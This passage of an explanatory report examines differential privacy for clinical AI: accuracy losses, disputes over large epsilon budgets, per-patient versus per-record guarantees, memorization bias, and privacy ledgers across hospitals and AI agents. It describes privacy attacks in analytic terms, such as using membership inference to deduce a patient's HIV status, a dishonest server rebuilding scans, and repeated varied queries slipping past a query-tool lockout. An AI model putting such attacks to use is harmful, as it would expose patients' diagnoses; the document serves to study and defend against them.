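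Distillation took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 3 hours for the ordinary model. The gain in measured privacy looks modest, since a membership attack averaged an AUC of 0.565 on the ordinary model and about 0.5 on the private ones. Some patients may still be exposed despite that average. Dufour and Duncan did not test whether the ordinary model would reveal a diagnosis.

The experiment started with a model pretrained on general text. The X-ray studies suggest that a model pretrained on medical text, or on the coding task itself, would lose less accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a small team can achieve with ordinary tools than of the best possible result.

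### A language model trained privately from the start

A hospital's privacy budget does not cover people whose data was already used to train a public language model. To protect such people too, Google trained a model with differential privacy from the first step. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open model trained this way, with 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

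Good results required large batches. Google used 2,048 specialized chips to train for 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The family-practice study had fewer notes than that in total. Few hospitals have the data or the computers to train this way.

According to its developers, the model is about as useful as ordinary models of a similar size from roughly five years earlier. The largest loss was in recalling facts. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 11%, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40% and GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap when the models wrote about scientific topics: 39.5% of the private model's claims were accurate on average, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. Differential privacy doesn't fully explain these gaps, because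 Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer method. But the loss in recall is consistent with differential privacy, since a fact that appears in few documents is hard to tell from noise. A medical model may lose facts about rare diseases in the same way.

### The quarrel over large budgets

Developers can avoid most of the accuracy loss by raising the privacy budget, ε. With ε at one billion, Ziller and colleagues found no statistically significant loss on the skin and liver images. But a budget that large may no longer protect anyone.

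Josep Domingo-Ferrer, David Sánchez and Alberto Blanco-Justicia argue in *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020) that a large ε does not give a meaningful privacy guarantee. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) contrasts the recommended limit of ε = 1 with Apple's use of values from 6 to 43, and cites one of the inventors of differential privacy, who called a value of 14 pointless. On this view, a developer who raises ε until accuracy recovers is only adding a little noise, as statistical offices did long before differential privacy, and must test the model for privacy leaks like any other. The review also reports that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than differential privacy did.

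In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) found that on complex tasks, settings that kept accuracy loss small gave meaningless privacy guarantees, while strong guarantees made the models useless. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from Dwork and her co-authors that reasoning about the guarantee "becomes unsound when ε is large".

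For DP-SGD, this criticism is right at very large budgets but too harsh at moderate ones. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) equates a common setting, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with a ρ of about 1.05. If the privacy loss behaves like that of a single release with Gaussian noise, an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can detect at most about 19% of the people in the training data. The same calculation gives about 2% at ε = 1, 79% at ε = 20 and 99% at ε = 32. So ε = 8 still gives a hospital a real but loose limit on membership attacks, while ε = 32 gives almost none.

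Ziller and colleagues accept that very large budgets do not stop membership attacks, but argue that an attacker who already has a patient's scan learns little by confirming that a hospital used it in training. They argue that patients care more about whether someone can recover the scan itself. To test whether this is possible, they simulated a dishonest server that coordinates training among several hospitals, chooses the network and its settings, and tries to rebuild each image from the updates it receives.

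Without differential privacy, the server recovered every image. At ε = 10⁹ it recovered none, because even slight noise spoiled the calculation. At ε = 10¹⁵, however, the server rebuilt 39% of the liver scans almost perfectly. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* found no sign that failed reconstructions revealed anything at ε = 10. Software that examined the rebuilt chest X-rays could not determine the patients' sex, and its estimates of their age were wrong by 19 years on average.

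The results from Ziller and colleagues are good evidence that a little noise stops one powerful attack on images during shared training. They are much weaker evidence about a finished model, which gives an attacker far less information than the individual updates do. The attack also required the server to have unusual control. When the server had to use a normal batch of 3,328 images, it recovered fewer than 5% of the radiology scans even without differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues warn that better attacks may come and that nobody should treat their results as permission to use any ε.

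The larger weakness is that a patient's HIV status, like membership in the training data, is a single yes or no, so it is far easier to recover than a scan. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables, illustrates this with randomized response, a method that flips each person's yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability. At ε ≈ 2.2, the recorded answer is still correct 90% of the time. In the same study, reconstruction of whole records stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while membership attacks on two of the methods kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000.

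Membership inference and reconstruction are also less separate than Ziller and colleagues' argument requires. Suppose an attacker knows everything in a woman's record except whether she has HIV. He can write out both versions of the record and run a membership attack on each. If the attack reliably tells the two apart, he learns her diagnosis. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows more generally, in a mathematical setting, how an attacker can use membership inference to recover the training data.

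*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that critics' complaints about the choice of ε may discourage developers from using differential privacy at all, which would leave patients worse off. Ziller and colleagues agree that a huge budget is better than none. That is plausible for images, where such a budget barely reduces accuracy. But the benefit may come from clipping rather than the guarantee, since clipping with almost no noise removed most of the leakage in Jagannatha and colleagues' test of GPT-2. A developer who uses an ε of a billion should describe it as a defense against known attacks, not as a privacy guarantee.

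The experiment to test whether a budget stops clinical language models from revealing diagnoses could also resolve most of this dispute. Researchers would need to add a model trained with clipping alone and models trained with budgets as large as a billion, and measure accuracy separately for rare diseases and small patient groups.

If clipping alone protected patients as well as a budget of a billion, the critics would be right that such a large ε is only a label. If only the versions with noise stopped the attacks on diagnoses, hospitals could find the smallest amount of noise that worked and measure how much accuracy they would have to give up. A simulated trial like the one for warfarin could then translate that loss into missed diagnoses or wrong doses. An ethics committee can weigh those harms against the risk of exposure more easily than it can weigh an AUC.

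## Should the budget count records or patients?

Most medical models trained with differential privacy use a single record, such as one X-ray or one note, as the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee protects. A patient with many records therefore gets a weaker guarantee than the published ε suggests. A budget that counts records gives the least protection to the patients with the most records, who are often the sickest and have the most sensitive information.

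### What twenty notes do to ε = 1

If a woman has 20 notes in a training set whose budget is ε = 1 per note, her guarantee weakens to ε = 20 under group privacy, the simple rule for related records, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records. The allowance for failure, δ, grows even faster. If δ is 10⁻⁵ for one note, it rises far above 1 for 20 notes, so she has no guarantee under this rule.

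The simple rule is too pessimistic for DP-SGD because it ignores the shape of the noise. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) gives a more exact rule for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, in which μ, the distance between the two bell curves that an attacker must tell apart, grows in proportion to the number of records. The last column of the table applies this rule to a budget of ε = 1 per note at δ = 10⁻⁵, treating the whole training run as one release with Gaussian noise.

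| Notes from one patient | ε by the simple rule | Largest growth in the attacker's odds | Highest chance of detecting the patient with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 times | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 times | 64% |
| 20 | 20 | 485 million times | 99.9% |

Even the more exact rule leaves a patient with 20 notes almost unprotected. Privacy loss grows much faster in this case than when a hospital trains 20 models on the same note. Each of those models has its own noise, which only partly cancels out when an attacker combines them, so the attacker would detect the note's author at most 13% of the time. When 20 notes go into one model, they can all shift it in the same direction, with only one set of noise to hide them.

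These are upper limits, and the actual figures would be far lower for a patient whose notes had little in common, but clinicians often copy text from one note to the next.

Record-level protection can be enough when a sensitive fact appears in only one record, such as a blood test for a sexually transmitted infection. But a hospital can rarely be sure of this, because the result may also appear in a referral letter and a discharge summary. *P3SGD* (2019) called image-level protection insufficient for microscope images of tissue, and defined its guarantee by adding or removing all of one patient's images.

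### Two ways to protect a whole patient

The hospital can keep at most k records from each patient, discard the rest and add enough noise to hide k records at once. If k is 1, each record comes from a different person, so ordinary DP-SGD protects patients without any change. But a patient with 20 ECGs then loses 19 of them, so the model learns less from people with long illnesses.

The best cap on records per person depends on the privacy budget. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Enron e-mails. Senders had written an average of 13 e-mails, but half had written no more than two and one had written 5,049. At ε = 1 per sender, the model predicted new text better with a cap of five e-mails than with a cap of two or ten. At ε = 8, a cap of ten was best. A larger cap gives the model more text but requires more noise, which matters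 less when the budget is loose.

Trying several caps on a model with hundreds of millions of parameters takes a lot of computation. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per person when the program draws records at random. They also prove that ε grows almost in proportion to the cap. Earlier calculations overestimated this growth as exponential, so developers had been adding far more noise than they needed.

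The other way is to clip each patient's total contribution. At each training step, the program samples patients at random instead of records. It adds up the gradients from all of each sampled patient's records and scales the sum down if its norm exceeds a threshold. The noise then has to hide only one clipped sum, whether the patient has one record or 90. Chua and colleagues' version samples a few records per person at each step and averages their gradients before clipping.

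In *Patient Privacy in Differentially Private Diagnostic Models*, Järv, Pahikkala and Airola (2026) compared these methods at ε = 10 per patient. They used a set of ECGs, with a single recording for most patients, and a set of skin photographs, with about 16 per patient. The table gives the AUC for diagnosing heart conditions from the ECGs and melanoma from the photographs.

| Method | ECGs used | AUC | Skin photographs used | AUC |
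|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per patient | 15,023 | 0.90 | 2,056 | 0.61 |
| Up to three per patient | 17,153 | 0.79 | 6,167 | 0.67 |
| Up to seven per patient | not tested | not tested | 12,314 | 0.65 |
| All records, total clipped | 17,418 | 0.89 | 33,126 | 0.70 |

For the ECGs, keeping one record per patient discarded almost no data and did as well as clipping each patient's total. Raising the cap to three added only 14% more recordings, but the noise had to be set as if every patient had three, so it more than doubled and accuracy fell sharply. For the skin photographs, clipping each patient's total was clearly better than keeping one image per patient, because it used 16 times as many images.

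None of these models is ready for a clinic. The same ECG network scored 0.98 without differential privacy, and the best entry in a 2017 contest on the same melanoma test images scored 0.87. With only 2,056 patients, any method of guaranteeing privacy for each patient substantially reduces performance. Clipping also made training about three times slower. The researchers did not count the privacy lost while choosing their training settings.

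Results on a larger collection are more encouraging. In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues used 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 people, who had between 1 and 92 images each. They gave every patient the same budget of ε = 8 and split it across that patient's images. For patients with many images, they either sampled the images less often or clipped their gradients more tightly. The models did about as well as one that gave ε = 8 to each image, which is a much weaker guarantee. The method treats the number of images per patient as public, which is harmless for most people, but a count of 92 chest X-rays would probably reveal that someone is seriously ill.

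### The audit's results with differential privacy

In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, membership attacks on some patients with several records exceeded the success limit implied by a budget of ε = 1 per record. The researchers had expected this and concluded that protecting everyone from these attacks requires a budget per patient.

The excess alone is weak evidence. At ε = 1, the limit for a collection the size of the audit's mammograms is an AUC of about 0.57, barely better than guessing. The women contributed about 18 images each on average, and measurement error alone could raise the highest of 20 scores to about 0.58. Some patients above the limit may therefore have been no more exposed than the others.

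### How old records can mislead a diagnosis

A later experiment by the same group provides stronger evidence, and the harm involved needs no attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model assesses a patient whose old records helped to train it. In their example, a woman who contributed three normal ECGs returns years later with a heart attack. A model trained on her old ECGs may partly recognize her and give the heart attack a lower probability.

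They tested this on two collections of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records. In each, they trained models on patients' older records and tested them on later ones. As in the audit, they trained 200 models per dataset, with each patient's older records included in the training data for 100 of them. If the models trained with and without a patient's older records gave significantly different predictions for a later record, the patient's history was the cause. As a check, they also divided the models at random, and no record in any dataset showed a significant difference.

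The effect appeared in all four datasets. It was usually small, but sometimes the predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points. It faded with time, although the researchers still detected it in ECGs recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. It also varied with the type of model. In the emergency data, predictions changed for 2.25% of later records with a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), 0.12% with a neural network and 0.04% with a simple regression.

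Models that had trained on patients' old records more often missed conditions those records did not show when the patients returned. The same models looked better than they were on returning patients whose health had not changed. Since most returning patients have no new condition, a trial that does not separate the two groups could overrate a model.

The number of missed diagnoses was modest. The researchers had also divided the records in a way that raised the share of new conditions, and they compared accuracy only on later records whose predictions had changed. The experiment shows that the harm exists and which way it goes, but gives little indication of how many patients it would affect in a hospital. Still, it weakens the assumption that privacy always reduces accuracy, because the patients who gave their data may get worse diagnoses without privacy protection.

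### A budget per record and a budget per patient

The researchers then retrained smaller models on the two ECG collections at ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With a per-record budget, a substantial share of later ECGs showed the effect even at ε = 1. At the loosest budgets, some predictions moved by more than 40 percentage points.

With a per-patient budget, the effect almost disappeared. In the smaller collection, from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, it affected no later ECGs at ε = 1, 10 or 100 and two at ε = 1,000. In the larger collection, from Massachusetts General Hospital, it affected none at any budget.

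At ε = 1,000, the models trained on the Boston ECGs still reacted measurably to as many as 74,070 of their training records, but this effect hardly carried over to the same patients' later records. A budget that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain this result. The researchers had kept only the most recent ECG from each patient, which may largely explain it, because a model that sees a person once has less chance to learn what is constant about that person's heartbeat. Clipping and noise may also have helped.

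Keeping one ECG per patient cut the training data from 475,512 recordings to 146,332 in the Boston collection, and from 6.1 million to 1.8 million in the other. Diagnostic accuracy also fell, but Knolle and colleagues think their figures overstate the accuracy lost to privacy, because part of the drop comes from discarding recordings. Järv and colleagues' results on skin images support this view. Clipping each patient's total contribution let them keep all the images and produced a better model than keeping one image per patient.

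### Counting patients requires a link between their records

Counting per patient requires knowing which records belong to the same person. Public datasets often lack this information, including the skin photographs in the audit. Järv and colleagues call the lack of patient identifiers the main obstacle to further experiments.

Data holders have a good reason to leave identifiers out, because a code that joins a patient's records also makes linkage attacks easier. In a city of 400,000, three notes might each describe something true of 500 residents. An attacker with only one of the notes has 500 candidates. If a code shows that all three notes concern one person, and the facts are independent, the chance that anyone else in the city fits all three is less than one in a thousand. The Italian regulator objected to IQVIA's database partly because it used a permanent code of this kind.

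Memorization bias makes the conflict worse. A hospital could protect the people in the training data by having doctors read their new scans without the model, but after de-identification it cannot easily tell who those people are. Telling clinics who was in the training data would reveal what a membership attack tries to find out. Excluding these people from model-assisted reading also becomes impractical as datasets grow. Germany's breast screening program, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens.

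Counting patients by code can still go wrong. A woman who registered at a hospital under her maiden name and later under her married name may have two codes. If each code has a budget of ε = 1, adding the two gives her a weaker guarantee of ε = 2. A model can also learn something about one sister from the other's scans, because relatives resemble one another.

Some records, such as a delivery note about a mother and her baby, belong to more than one person. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh et al. (2025) studied how to choose training examples so that each person is connected to only a limited number, and found that a simple greedy method was hard to beat. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026), which enforces both a per-record and a per-person budget, assumes that each record has one owner and leaves shared records for later work.

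### Who should hold the link

One answer is for a trusted party that knows patients' identities to give developers a different code for each patient in each project, as many secure environments already do. It could use names and dates of birth to find people with two registrations, which a developer with de-identified data cannot do. But the code would still link a patient's whole history within a project, so the risk of a linkage attack there would remain. The trusted party would also hold a list of patients' identities that could be a target for theft.

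The developer does not need to know which records belong to the same patient. The hospital knows, so it can select one record per patient, remove the patient codes and hand over only those records. Each record then belongs to a different person, so training at ε = 1 per record protects each patient at ε = 1. This suits collections like Järv and colleagues' ECGs, where few patients have a second recording. For the Boston ECGs, it would mean discarding 69% of the training data.

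Kaiser and colleagues' second method could avoid most of that loss. It clips each image's gradient according to how many images the patient has, so a developer would need that number but no code. A rare number such as 92 could single out a patient, so the hospital would have to cap the number.

Clipping each patient's total requires linking that patient's records during training. In a secure environment, the training program could use the patient codes without showing them to the researchers, and the finished model would be exported without them. This is probably the best arrangement for patients with long histories, because it keeps their records in use while protecting their codes. It depends on the environment's staff preventing researchers from printing the codes or saving them with the model.

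Nobody can calculate the true ε per patient for old collections that no longer link records to patients. A developer who uses such a collection can publish the ε for a single record along with the ε that would apply to someone with 5, 10 or 20 records, so that a hospital or patient can see how quickly the protection weakens as the number of records grows.

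## Who keeps the account when many models use the same patients?

A per-patient privacy guarantee covers one training run. When a second team trains on the same patients, the privacy loss grows, and often neither team knows how much of the privacy budget the other has used. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) notes that organizations mostly report the guarantee for each release as if it were the only one. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a woman's records were in a shared training set, and that independent attacks on two models would each make him 75% sure on their own. Together they make him 90% sure, because two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1.

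A privacy ledger records the cumulative privacy loss for a dataset or a patient. Computer scientists have worked out how to keep one. Whether hospitals could use one for clinical records depends mostly on who would run it and who would have to stop using the records when the budget ran out.

### Hospital query tools

Hospitals faced a smaller version of this problem before anyone had defined differential privacy. Researchers planning a study want to know how many patients would qualify, and repeated counts can expose a person. *A security architecture for query tools used to access large biomedical databases* (Murphy and Chueh, 2002) describes an early defense in which the tool blurs each count and locks out users who keep repeating a query.

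i2b2's *Setfinder Query*, part of the manual for an open-source query tool that many hospitals use, gives the default settings. A user who may see only totals can run the same query seven times in 30 days. After that the software locks the account until an administrator reopens it. The limit is there because random noise averages out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the largest the setting allows, the average of seven answers has a standard deviation of about 0.76. The average of 100 answers would have one of 0.2, which gives away the exact count.

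The lockout is a crude budget. If the noise follows a bell curve, each of those counts has a ρ of 0.125, where ρ measures privacy loss and adds up over successive uses. Seven counts come to 0.875, or ε ≈ 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, for one user asking one question in one month. The tool does not carry this total over to the next month or to other users, and rewording the question resets it to zero. By default, the tool also returns zero whenever the true count is 3 or less, so someone who already knows of three patients with a rare disease learns from any nonzero answer that there is a fourth. The tool applies this rule to the true count, without noise, so no small ε can bound what it reveals.

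ENACT, a US network for querying hospital records, still uses such blurring. It shifts each count up or down by as much as 10 and rounds to the nearest five, according to *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*. Running the same query again can return a different count.

In *Protecting count queries in study design* (2012), Vinterbo, Sarwate and Boxwala proposed a privacy budget for these tools. Each count would use a measured amount of the budget, and administrators would give researchers an allowance and track how much they used. Researchers could choose how large the error should be and whether counts should tend to be too high or too low. Under a privacy budget, the system refuses any query that needs more than the amount left. In an example from NIST, a database has a total ε of 1 and earlier queries have used 0.5, so the system refuses a request for 0.8.

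### Dividing the records into blocks

If a single privacy budget covers the whole database, all research must stop once that budget is used up, even on patients who register the following year. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that solves this by splitting the data into blocks, each with its own budget. A training run can combine many blocks, but it uses up budget only in the blocks it reads. When a block reaches its limit, the system retires it permanently, while new blocks start with their full budgets.

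The method works because each person's data sits in only one block, and a run that never reads that block cannot reveal anything about the people in it. The privacy loss for the whole collection is therefore that of its most heavily used block, not the sum over all blocks.

Sage mainly defines blocks by time, such as one day's data, which protects single events. In a hospital, a patient who comes back every year would then have records in many blocks. Because the loss for k related records grows with k squared, her ρ could reach 25 times the ceiling if she had records in five blocks. Defining blocks by patient avoids this by keeping all her records together. But if her block retires in 2030 and she develops cancer in 2032, no new model can learn from the cancer records.

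New blocks of patients also arrive slowly. Lécuyer and colleagues doubt that a mature company gains new users fast enough, but suggest that hospitals might gain enough patients for "modest workloads". They tested their system, Sage, on much faster streams. With a ceiling of ε = 1, it could handle about 17 new models a day on data that included 16,000 taxi rides an hour. At that rate, the taxi data gains as many rides in half a day as the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV gained patients in more than a decade.

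### Budgets that teams choose as they go

Most rules for adding up privacy losses assume that the number of training runs, and the ε of each, are fixed in advance. Real teams look at one model before choosing the ε of the next. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this case. A filter checks before each run whether it would push the total loss past a limit set at the start. An odometer has no limit and gives an upper bound on the loss so far. That bound must hold whenever someone checks it, so it is somewhat looser than a filter's. Sage's access rule is a filter on each block, and its proof builds on this work.

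A hospital that isn't ready to refuse any team access to its records could start with a privacy odometer, which keeps a running total of privacy loss without enforcing a limit. The hospital would at least learn how fast privacy loss was adding up across its teams.

In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic keep a separate account of privacy loss for each person, based on how much that person's data affected the training. In DP-SGD, ignoring random sampling, this loss grows with the square of the gradient's length. A letter whose gradient has a length of 0.1 adds a hundredth as much loss as one whose gradient reaches a clipping threshold of 1. Letters with small gradients, such as those about typical patients, could therefore stay in use for much longer than the standard account allows.

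The accounts are sensitive, because a patient whose budget is nearly gone is probably unusual. The hospital therefore could not show the accounts to developers. The filter also drops unusual patients first, and a model already learns least about those patients.

### One hospital with three teams

Suppose a hospital gains 20,000 new patients a year. It groups patients into blocks by the year they first registered, keeps all their later records in the same block, and caps each block at ρ = 0.5 (ε ≈ 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶). Three teams build models to predict readmission, sepsis and falls, and each retrains every January on all the open blocks. A team makes ten trial runs at ρ = 0.002 each to choose its settings, then trains the final model at ρ = 0.03. Each retraining therefore uses 0.05, and the three teams together use 0.15 a year from each open block.

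| January of | Spent on 2026 patients | Spent on 2027 patients | Spent on 2028 patients | Spent on 2029 patients | Patients per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.15 | | | | 20,000 |
| 2028 | 0.30 | 0.15 | | | 40,000 |
| 2029 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | | 60,000 |
| 2030 | Closed at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 60,000 |

In 2030 the oldest block has only 0.05 of its privacy budget left, enough for one team but not three. From then on, every model trains on about 60,000 patients, however long the hospital keeps records. If the hospital had kept a single budget for the whole database, it would have had to stop all three projects in 2030.

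Trial runs account for 40% of the ε spent. If the teams chose their settings on public data, each block would last five years and each model could use 100,000 patients. If each team made 100 trials instead of ten, the three teams would spend 0.69 in the first year and exceed the cap. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026), which used MIMIC, shows that counting trials against the budget is practical. It splits its total ε between training and choosing between models.

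Lécuyer and colleagues suggest a way to limit the privacy budget used by a search. A team starts with a small ε and doubles it until the model is good enough. If it tries 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and succeeds on the last, the failed attempts use 0.7 and the total is 1.5. In the worst case, an ε just above 0.4 would have been enough, so the search used nearly four times the necessary amount.

Testing a model on held-out patients also uses up some of the privacy budget, because the accuracy figure depends on their records. The noise in that figure can mislead the hospital. In Sage's tests, 25% to 38% of the private models that passed the usual checks missed their quality target, compared with 5% to 8% of the ordinary models. Stricter checks that allowed for the noise cut the share to below 1%, but they needed more data.

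### Charging for each answer

A hospital could also train models without noise, keep them on its own servers and add noise to each answer. Researchers call this private prediction. For example, the hospital splits its patients into 100 groups and trains a model on each. To assess a new patient for sepsis, it counts how many models predict sepsis and adds noise to the count. Each past patient belongs to one group, so each can change only one model's prediction.

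If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a vote of 80 to 20 still gives a clear answer, and each answer uses ρ = 0.005. A budget of 0.05 would allow ten answers, and a budget of 0.5 would allow 100. An emergency department that sees 200 patients a day and asks one question about each would use up the larger budget in half a day. More careful accounting shows a smaller privacy loss when the models nearly all agree, but the total still grows with use. A model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions with no privacy loss beyond that of its training.

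Private prediction therefore suits important questions that are rarely asked. It also suits a hospital that wants to use the noisy answers as labels for training a second model on other patients' records, because doctors can query the second model as often as they like without using up more of the original patients' privacy budget.

Systems that look up records while answering a question face the same choice. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, contrasts private retrieval, which uses privacy budget on the content it retrieves, with a private synthetic collection, which uses budget when it is created and can then be queried without using more.

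### Dividing a limited budget among teams

If several teams want the same block, someone must decide who gets it. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) extends Kubernetes, software that assigns computing work to servers, to treat the privacy budget as a resource like memory or processor time. But the privacy budget differs from those resources in two ways. Memory becomes available again when a job ends, but nobody can recover spent privacy budget. And giving a model half the budget it needs may be useless, because the result would be too inaccurate.

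The scheduler in that paper aims for fairness among jobs. *DPack* (2022) aims to fit in as many jobs as possible and finds that the two goals conflict. Neither goal is quite right for a hospital. Unless a committee had weighted the projects by expected benefit, packing would favor five small predictors over one large language model for the same budget, even if the language model would help more patients.

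The first team to use a block can also use up its privacy budget before anyone has thought of a better use for it. *Big Bird* (2025) studies this problem among websites that share a budget but do not trust each other, and combines the budget with quotas. A hospital could similarly reserve a third of each block's budget for projects that start after the block's second year.

LinkedIn avoided much of the conflict in its advertising statistics by keeping a separate budget for each analyst. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) assumes that analysts do not pool their results and that user data changes fast enough to justify refreshing the budgets. Hospitals could defend the first assumption for contracted researchers who see only their own results, but it fails for published models because one attacker can download them all. The second assumption fails for an HIV diagnosis, which does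 not change over time.

### Records that are already in use

None of this accounting existed when researchers started to use the most important collections. Many groups have trained models on MIMIC, and approved researchers around the world study UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million British volunteers. Neither has kept a shared record of privacy loss. Most of the models came from ordinary training, which adds no noise and so has no finite ε, so nobody can calculate a starting total for such a record. Nor can anyone count the privacy loss from what people do with copies they downloaded years ago.

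Each paper that reports a budget starts its count from zero. The MIMIC study that counted model selection toward its budget used its own total, between 0.5 and 10. Knolle and colleagues trained 5,200 models for their study of memorization bias. On each of their two ECG collections, one of them drawn from MIMIC's hospital, the differential privacy tests alone used 200 models for each combination of four ε values and two privacy units. If each patient was in half of the models with a per-patient budget, simple addition would give that patient a total ε of more than 110,000.

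That total would not describe a real danger, since the researchers built these models to measure memorization and did not need to publish them. But it shows that a ledger needs a rule for internal work. A sensible rule would count whatever is released against the budget, including the choice of which model to release, and would record internal audits separately. Even then, the audit's published figures have no added noise, so a strict ledger has no valid entry for them.

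Hospitals can start tracking privacy budgets with new patients. Küchler and colleagues describe a practice called user rotation, in which an organization stops using data from people whose budget is spent and brings in others. A hospital could open accounts for everyone who registers from 2027 and label older patients' totals as unknown. It would lose little, since no privacy guarantee can be calculated for the older patients now.

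Privacy loss is harder to track for patients who visit more than one hospital. *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* gives the example of three hospitals with 100,000, 80,000 and 50,000 patients. Unless they link their records, the hospitals can tell only that they have between 100,000 and 230,000 different patients. If each hospital caps ρ at 0.5, someone who visits all three could be exposed to a total ρ of 1.5, or ε ≈ 10.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The network can add the hospitals' losses as if everyone had visited all three, which wastes budget, or let a trusted party link the records, which carries the usual risks of linkage. England's national patient number would help with linking, but the United States has no such number.

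The entries can also be wrong. *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI* (2025) corrects its earlier versions by counting all 50 rounds of training, which brings the total ε to about 1,434 on one collection of breast images and 513 on one of chest images. Both collections were public benchmarks, so no patient lost a promised protection. *HIV-PrivFed*, a study of HIV testing, aimed for ε between about 1 and 8 but ended up between 22 and 224, which the paper says gives no practically meaningful guarantee. A hospital would be safer if its own software measured each run and recorded the result, rather than relying on the figure a team had planned.

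Even if every entry in the account is correct, the total may not be useful. Küchler and colleagues point out that releases often protect different units, such as a person, a month of activity or one record, so their ε values are not comparable. A single limit for everything also has to be loose enough for machine learning, which makes it far too loose for a simple count. They propose keeping several limits, for example a tight one for published tables, a looser one for models and another for each sensitive attribute. A hospital could then set a stricter limit for anything that uses HIV status than for the rest of the record.

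### Who chooses ε

In *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare*, Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026) call for privacy-budget ledgers across health institutions and suggest tying ε to a harm that patients understand. They give the example of a heart patient who is considering joining a trial. The general population has a 0.01% risk of a stroke that would cost an insurer $30,000. The patient's condition raises that risk by 2 percentage points, which adds $600 to the premium. If the trial is private at ε = 1, its results can raise the insurer's estimate of the risk by at most 0.017 percentage points, which adds about $5.

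The answer depends heavily on the insurer's initial estimate. If that estimate were 1% instead of 0.01%, the same ε would allow a rise of 1.7 percentage points and an increase of about $515. The calculation also leaves out what can be learned from the trial about everyone with the condition. Someone still has to decide how large a rise is acceptable.

In practice, institutions have negotiated the total ε. The US Census Bureau published test data in April 2021 with a total of 12.2. Users said the figures were not accurate enough, and the Bureau raised the total to 19.61 for the 2020 redistricting files. Rahimian and colleagues found few large uses of differential privacy in healthcare, with one possible exception, the birth records that Israel's Ministry of Health released in 2024. That release had a total ε of just under 10, which puts almost no formal limit on membership attacks. NIST's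 guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims do not set a value for health records.

A public list of past privacy choices might help. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed one in 2019, and OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* describes a working version that began with 21 real deployments. The blogger Ted keeps a similar list, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, with projects that do not publish their parameters at the end. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) proposed that NIST host a registry. Howarth, a co-author of the proposal, gave an approximate launch date of August 2026 in his slides, but the co-authors were still revising the proposal in March.

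A registry of the privacy budgets used in each deployment would show a hospital what others had considered reasonable, but a list of generous budgets could make the next generous one look normal. It would also record each deployment separately, so it would not show the total privacy loss for patients whose records were used in several.

### Secure environments and AI agents

Trusted research environments are the obvious place for a ledger, because they already hold the records, identify every user and log every export. Adding an entry for each release would be little extra work for their staff. Proposals to do this still lack detail. Lifebit, a company that sells software for such environments, argues on its blog that a privacy budget should govern what leaves them, and it has a commercial interest in making that case. Rahimian and colleagues outline a "control plane" to coordinate privacy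 tools across sites, but they present it as a research agenda, not a working system.

AI agents make the question more urgent. A researcher might run ten counts in an afternoon, but an agent could run 500. If one patient fell into all 500 groups, the total ρ would be 62.5 even at the query tool's largest noise setting, leaving that patient no protection. The lockout would never trigger because every query differed from the last. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls accounting for a whole session, rather than for each query, an open problem.

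*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) shows what such an account might look like. It sets a cap on private calls in advance. Every call counts, including retries and calls that return nothing, and the agent stops at the cap. In the paper's example, four candidate prompts with up to eight attempts each use 32 × 0.025 = 0.8 of the privacy budget, choosing between them uses 0.3, and two later lookups use 0.5, for a total of ε = 1.6. The agent is a personal assistant, but the same rule would suit one that queries a hospital database.

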